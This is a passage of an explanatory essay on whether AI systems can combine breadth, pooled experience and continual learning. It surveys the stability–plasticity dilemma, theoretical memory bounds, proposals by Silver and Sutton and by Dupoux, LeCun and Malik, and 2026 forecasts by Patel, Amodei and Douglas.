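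It is also easy to mistake a technical obstacle for a fundamental one. In March 2026 the best language models scored below 1% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, which seemed to reflect a limit of their design. By September a newer language model with better memory software had almost completed the games.

Baseten (2026), a company that runs AI models for other businesses, mixes two kinds of obstacle. It argues that continual learning is inseparable from specialization because remembering takes more resources as the range of things to remember grows. It also says that a model kept general is "fighting thermodynamics", which, taken literally, would be a fundamental limit rather than a matter of resources. Physics does set a minimum energy for erasing a bit of memory, but the minimum for a whole terabyte at room temperature is about 20 billionths of a joule. A phone uses tens of millions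 of times as much energy every second.

Finite storage is a fundamental limit, but current systems are far from reaching it. A 100-byte note on each of a billion shops would take up 100 gigabytes, a tenth of the space that the weights of Composer 2's base model occupy. Getting a network to use that much information well is harder than storing it.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in Transformer, argues that language models would transform the world even without continual learning. Patel thinks that the lack of it holds models back from general intelligence. Both could be right. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, does disagree with Patel. He expects that simply scaling up current systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning, so he sees the obstacle as the cost of scaling, while Patel thinks a method is missing.

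### An argument from systems that exist

The simplest case for thinking the combination possible goes like this:

1. Game agents became superhuman by pooling the experience of many copies.
2. Language models can do a very wide range of tasks.
3. Human brains are general and keep learning for life.
4. Therefore one system could do all of this.

The first premise is true of games with exact rules, although the attacks on KataGo show that superhuman play can hide serious weaknesses. The second premise is also true, but language models get their breadth largely from human writing.

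A person can learn almost any job, but nobody has the skills of every job at once, as Patel's merged worker would. Nor do people learn general intelligence from nothing in a single lifetime. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) note in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that no animal begins with a randomly initialised network, because evolution has already shaped its nervous system.

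Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Traits that exist separately may conflict, and even traits that can be combined in pairs may not all be compatible. In the same way, any two of the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} share a number, but no number is in all three. DeepSeek's R1 combined breadth with pooled experience during training, people combine breadth with lifelong learning, and Cursor's Composer combines pooled experience with learning in use, though only for programming. These examples make a system with all the traits more plausible, but they don't prove that one can exist.

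The likeliest source of conflict is what Stephen Grossberg's work in the 1980s made known as the stability–plasticity dilemma. As *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* explains, a learner that changes too easily forgets, and one that changes too little can't learn. Suppose a program stores everything it believes about prices in a single number, 0 for dollars and 1 for cents, and moves that number a fraction α of the way toward each new example. It has learned from one shop that prices are in dollars, so the number is 0. After n examples from a shop that uses cents, the number is

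1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

With α at 0.1, ten examples move the number to 0.65, so the program learns most of the new rule and loses most of the old one. With α at 0.01, they move it only to 0.10, so the program keeps most of the old rule but learns little of the new one. For any α, a gain for one shop is an equal loss for the other.

This is a limit of the design, because the program could store a second number for the second shop. It would then need a way to tell which shop it was working for. The brain seems to do something similar. According to Transformer, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in groups of neurons that overlap little, while the neocortex changes slowly. People still forget things, but a new skill seldom erases an old one.

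Pooling could make the dilemma worse, because copies doing different jobs learn conflicting lessons. Nobody knows how much separate storage a network would need to keep those lessons apart.

A thought experiment suggests that pooling what separate copies learn is the uncertain part. Suppose a computer could simulate a human brain in full detail, a possibility Sotala considered in 2012. The simulation would be general and would keep learning. Its owner could copy it exactly and, with fast enough hardware, run it faster than a biological brain. But two copies that had spent a year in different jobs would have different connections, and there is no reason to expect that averaging those connections would produce a brain with both sets of skills. The copies might have to teach each other in words, as people do.

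### What a proof of impossibility would have to show

To prove that the combination is impossible, someone would have to find a task that no learner of any design could perform and show that the combination requires it. The proof also couldn't rule out anything that already exists, such as general learners that keep learning for decades, as people do.

Theorists have proved limits on continual learning, but these limits apply to more demanding goals. In *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard* (2020), Jeremias Knoblauch, Hisham Husain and Tom Diethe showed that a learner guaranteed never to forget would, in general, need a perfect memory of the past and have to solve problems that no known method solves quickly in every case. Finding the best possible weights for even a tiny neural network can be just as hard in the worst case, but developers can still train huge networks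 because they need only good weights.

In *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* (2022), Xi Chen, Christos Papadimitriou and Binghui Peng studied a learner that meets k tasks in order and must remain good at all of them. They found that in the worst case its memory has to grow in proportion to k, which is no better than keeping a separate learner for each task, but that it needs much less memory if it can go through the tasks several times. A company can make these repeated passes if it keeps records of its model's work. Real jobs also have a lot in common, unlike the tasks in such worst-case proofs.

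Never forgetting may not be the right goal. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) questions the common assumption that a lifelong learner should retain everything and approximate a model trained on all its tasks together. If the shop switches from cents to dollars, an assistant that keeps applying the old rule is worse than one that has forgotten it.

These theorems therefore rule out a perfect learner with limited memory, but a useful general system requires much less than perfection. The theorems don't prove that such a system can be built, though for now the obstacle looks more like a missing method than a fundamental limit.

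### Silver and Sutton's bet on experience

Silver and Sutton argue that human data limits how far models can improve. The most useful text is running out, and it doesn't contain theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet. Relying on people to judge a model's answers is limiting too, because a person can't reward an idea without recognising that it is good. For example, a weak chess player grading AlphaZero's moves might mark down sound knight sacrifices.

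Their alternative is a reward based on what happens in the world. If a user wants to get fitter, a network could combine measurements from a watch into a score. A simple version would be

r = a · sleep + b · steps − c · resting heart rate

where a, b and c set how much each measurement counts. The agent would learn to raise r, and the user's satisfaction would slowly adjust a, b and c. If the user walked much more but felt exhausted, the system would lower b. Silver and Sutton hope that a little human feedback could guide a great deal of independent learning in this way.

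The hardest problem for this proposal is speed, because most signals from the world arrive slowly. Silver and Sutton propose that the agent plan inside a learned model of the world, which would reduce the number of real trials but not eliminate them. They accept that physical experience will remain slow, and count this as a possible safety benefit because it could limit how fast AI systems improve themselves.

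Silver and Sutton's diagnosis has held up fairly well. Since R1, developers have improved language models by training them on their own attempts at problems with checkable results, which is learning from experience in Silver and Sutton's sense. But those models started from human text. AlphaProof, one of their main examples, trained on about a hundred thousand human proofs before generating a hundred million of its own. The success of these systems supports adding experience to human data, but it is little evidence about whether models can do without that data.

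Silver's new London-based company, Ineffable Intelligence, is testing the more radical idea. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that it aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence". Huang and Lin's announcement of Sequoia Capital's investment, *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describes a "superlearner" that would discover everything from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs through its own experience, without pre-training or imitation.

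A system that started by guessing at words would almost never earn a reward. Ineffable's plan avoids this by starting with simpler skills in what Huang and Lin call "a world built to teach it". However, somebody has to build that world, and the agent must then move from simulation to reality, which Silver and Sutton themselves say earlier game agents never did. The self-play experiment by Cowsik and colleagues shows, on a very small scale, that a network starting from random weights can learn general patterns without human text.

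Fortune (2026) reported in September that Wojciech Czarnecki would lead the company's science team and Chris Apps would lead what the company calls "mission acceleration". Both worked with Silver on AlphaStar, so the company has people with experience building large game agents, though AlphaStar relied heavily on imitating human games.

### Dupoux, LeCun and Malik's call for a different architecture

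Dupoux and colleagues agree with Silver and Sutton that a system should learn from its own actions, but think this requires a new overall design. In their view, current models don't really learn by themselves, because engineers choose the data, decide when to switch from predicting text to reinforcement learning, watch for problems and adjust the rewards. They write that a model learns "essentially *nothing*" once it is in use.

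They propose three connected parts:

- **System A** learns by observing, as a language model does when it predicts text.
- **System B** learns by acting, as a game agent does.
- **System M** decides what to learn from and when to switch between observing, acting and replaying memories.

Suppose a coding assistant with this design expects a discount of $2 but sees the shop's test page take off two cents. System M would detect the large prediction error and save the episode. It might then have System B ask the programmer about units, and later replay the episode to teach System A the convention. In today's systems, people do most of System M's work. For example, when Composer started asking questions to avoid risky edits, Cursor's engineers noticed the pattern and changed the reward.

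Each part needs the others to work before it can learn much. Dupoux and colleagues would therefore copy evolution, with an outer loop that adjusts the starting design, φ, and an inner loop in which each agent lives and learns. In simplified form, the outer loop looks for

φ* = argmin over φ of L(the life of an agent that starts from φ)

where L is low for an agent that learns well throughout its life. System M stays fixed during each life and changes only between lives.

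An entire life provides just one data point for the outer loop, and Dupoux and colleagues expect to need millions of lives. If a life took an hour on one graphics processor, a million lives would take 114 years on that processor, or about six weeks on a thousand. If each life needed as much training as OpenAI's Rerun, which took two months on a large cluster, a million lives would take the same cluster more than 160,000 years. The idea is practical only if the inner learner comes to need very little compute.

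Their paper describes three kinds of obstacle: today's models have the wrong design, nobody has a working method for training a better one, and the most obvious method requires too many resources. They conclude that fully autonomous learning across many fields is "probably decades away", so they consider it difficult but don't claim it is impossible. They regard MuZero and Dreamer as evidence that observing and acting already work well together in limited settings.

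Later results cast doubt on the claim by Dupoux and colleagues that models in use learn almost nothing. As one test of autonomous learning, they suggest comparing how many attempts a system and a person need to learn a new video game. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra, a conventional language model, passed an easy version of this test by learning small, unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people needed, with its weights frozen.

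Their paper anticipates part of this objection by calling various ways of adapting a model during use "minor variations over an overall rigid system" and contrasting them with a child who learns an entire language. Astra's games take people about 20 minutes, and it lost what it had learned when each game ended. It's fair to say that current models lack a child's kind of learning, but "essentially nothing" is too strong. The case for a new architecture now depends on tasks that take months.

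### Patel and Sutskever on the bottleneck

Patel has called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that researchers won't solve within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed on Patel's podcast in 2025, according to Transformer. In an interview that The Decoder describes, Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models and has since founded Core Automation, argued that people have no separate learning mode and that models will stay limited until they also learn all the time.

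In his later essay, Patel gives the best argument against his own view. He puts the sample efficiency of training at a millionth of a person's, but a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Users need the finished model to learn quickly within a session, and it is getting better at this. A new employee may take six months to become useful. If a model could keep six months of work in its input, it might become useful without any change to its weights.

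Whether six months of experience would fit in a model's input window depends on what the model has to remember. A person who heard or read 150 words a minute for eight hours a day would take in 72,000 words, or roughly 96,000 tokens. Over 125 working days, that is 12 million tokens. Transformer put the largest input windows at one to two million tokens in early 2026, so fitting this much looks like a problem of cost. But a coding agent can use a million tokens in a single session. At ten sessions a day, it would produce 1.25 billion tokens in six months, about a thousand times what the largest windows hold, and would have to discard or compress most of them.

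Patel replies that practice works only if a field is both checkable and "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can attempt the same task in a simulator that resets exactly. Programming is grindable, but a model would have to learn work like winning an election from a small amount of unrepeatable experience. Patel doubts that practice on coding tasks will teach it to learn that way.

Patel finds support in a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who told him that models may do worse with long inputs because developers train them on shorter ones. To Patel, this suggests that skill at short tasks doesn't carry over to long ones, though he says he may be reading too much into the remark. It could just as easily mean that developers should train on longer inputs, in which case the obstacle would be the expense of training.

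Patel also argues that it is wasteful for models to learn so little from being used. He estimates that laboratories spend 30% to 50% of their computing power running models for users, and that this work hardly improves the models. Yet it provides information that no training environment can, such as how a particular company works and which mistakes the model makes there. Keeping all of this as text would be impractical, and he argues that compressing experience into weights helps people generalise from it.

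Astra's results support the optimists on learning within a session. They are weaker evidence against Patel's point about waste, because even an excellent learner has to relearn a job if it starts each time from the same weights. Shared notes can reduce this relearning, but only for knowledge that can be put into words.

### Amodei and Douglas on an early solution

In August 2025 Amodei said that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems", according to Transformer. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026) traces Douglas's prediction to the No Priors podcast.

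Amodei's remark didn't give outsiders a way to check his evidence, and his company benefits when people expect rapid progress. But the history of the field supports his view. Patel acknowledges that many supposedly fundamental problems in language processing were overcome once developers used enough computing power. ARC-AGI-3 followed a similar course in 2026.

People who worked on the problem directly were more cautious. When an investor asked Ali Behrouz of Google how far Nested Learning had come toward continual learning, Behrouz said it might be enough, but he doubted it. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought the field was "three or four or five" big papers away. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (May 2026), Lampinen wrote of a growing sense that continual learning was one of the largest gaps between people and AI. He also thinks researchers have concentrated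 on the wrong problems.

Douglas didn't define "satisfying" in the remark, so whether his forecast has come true by December 2026 depends on the standard:

| What "solved" might mean | Best evidence by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The model keeps useful facts between sessions | Anthropic's models write notes and correct them | Largely met, if the fact fits in a note |
| Its weights improve through daily use | Cursor updates Composer as often as every five hours | Met for programming, with small gains |
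| It adds many lessons to its weights and keeps the old ones | A small model answered 46% of questions about 19 invented facts, and Google's sleep method did well on small models | Not shown at commercial scale |
| It learns an unfamiliar job over months | Astra learned games that take people about 20 minutes | Not shown |

With a few weeks left, the forecast looks wrong by the standard Patel and Sutskever have in mind. A laboratory could have a better, unpublished method, but the leading companies still improve their main models through new releases. Douglas was closer to being right if good notes and occasional updates to the weights count as a satisfying solution.

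A company with such a method might also choose to keep its model's weights frozen, because many techniques for testing and controlling models assume that the model stays the same (*What happens after we solve continual learning?*, 2025).
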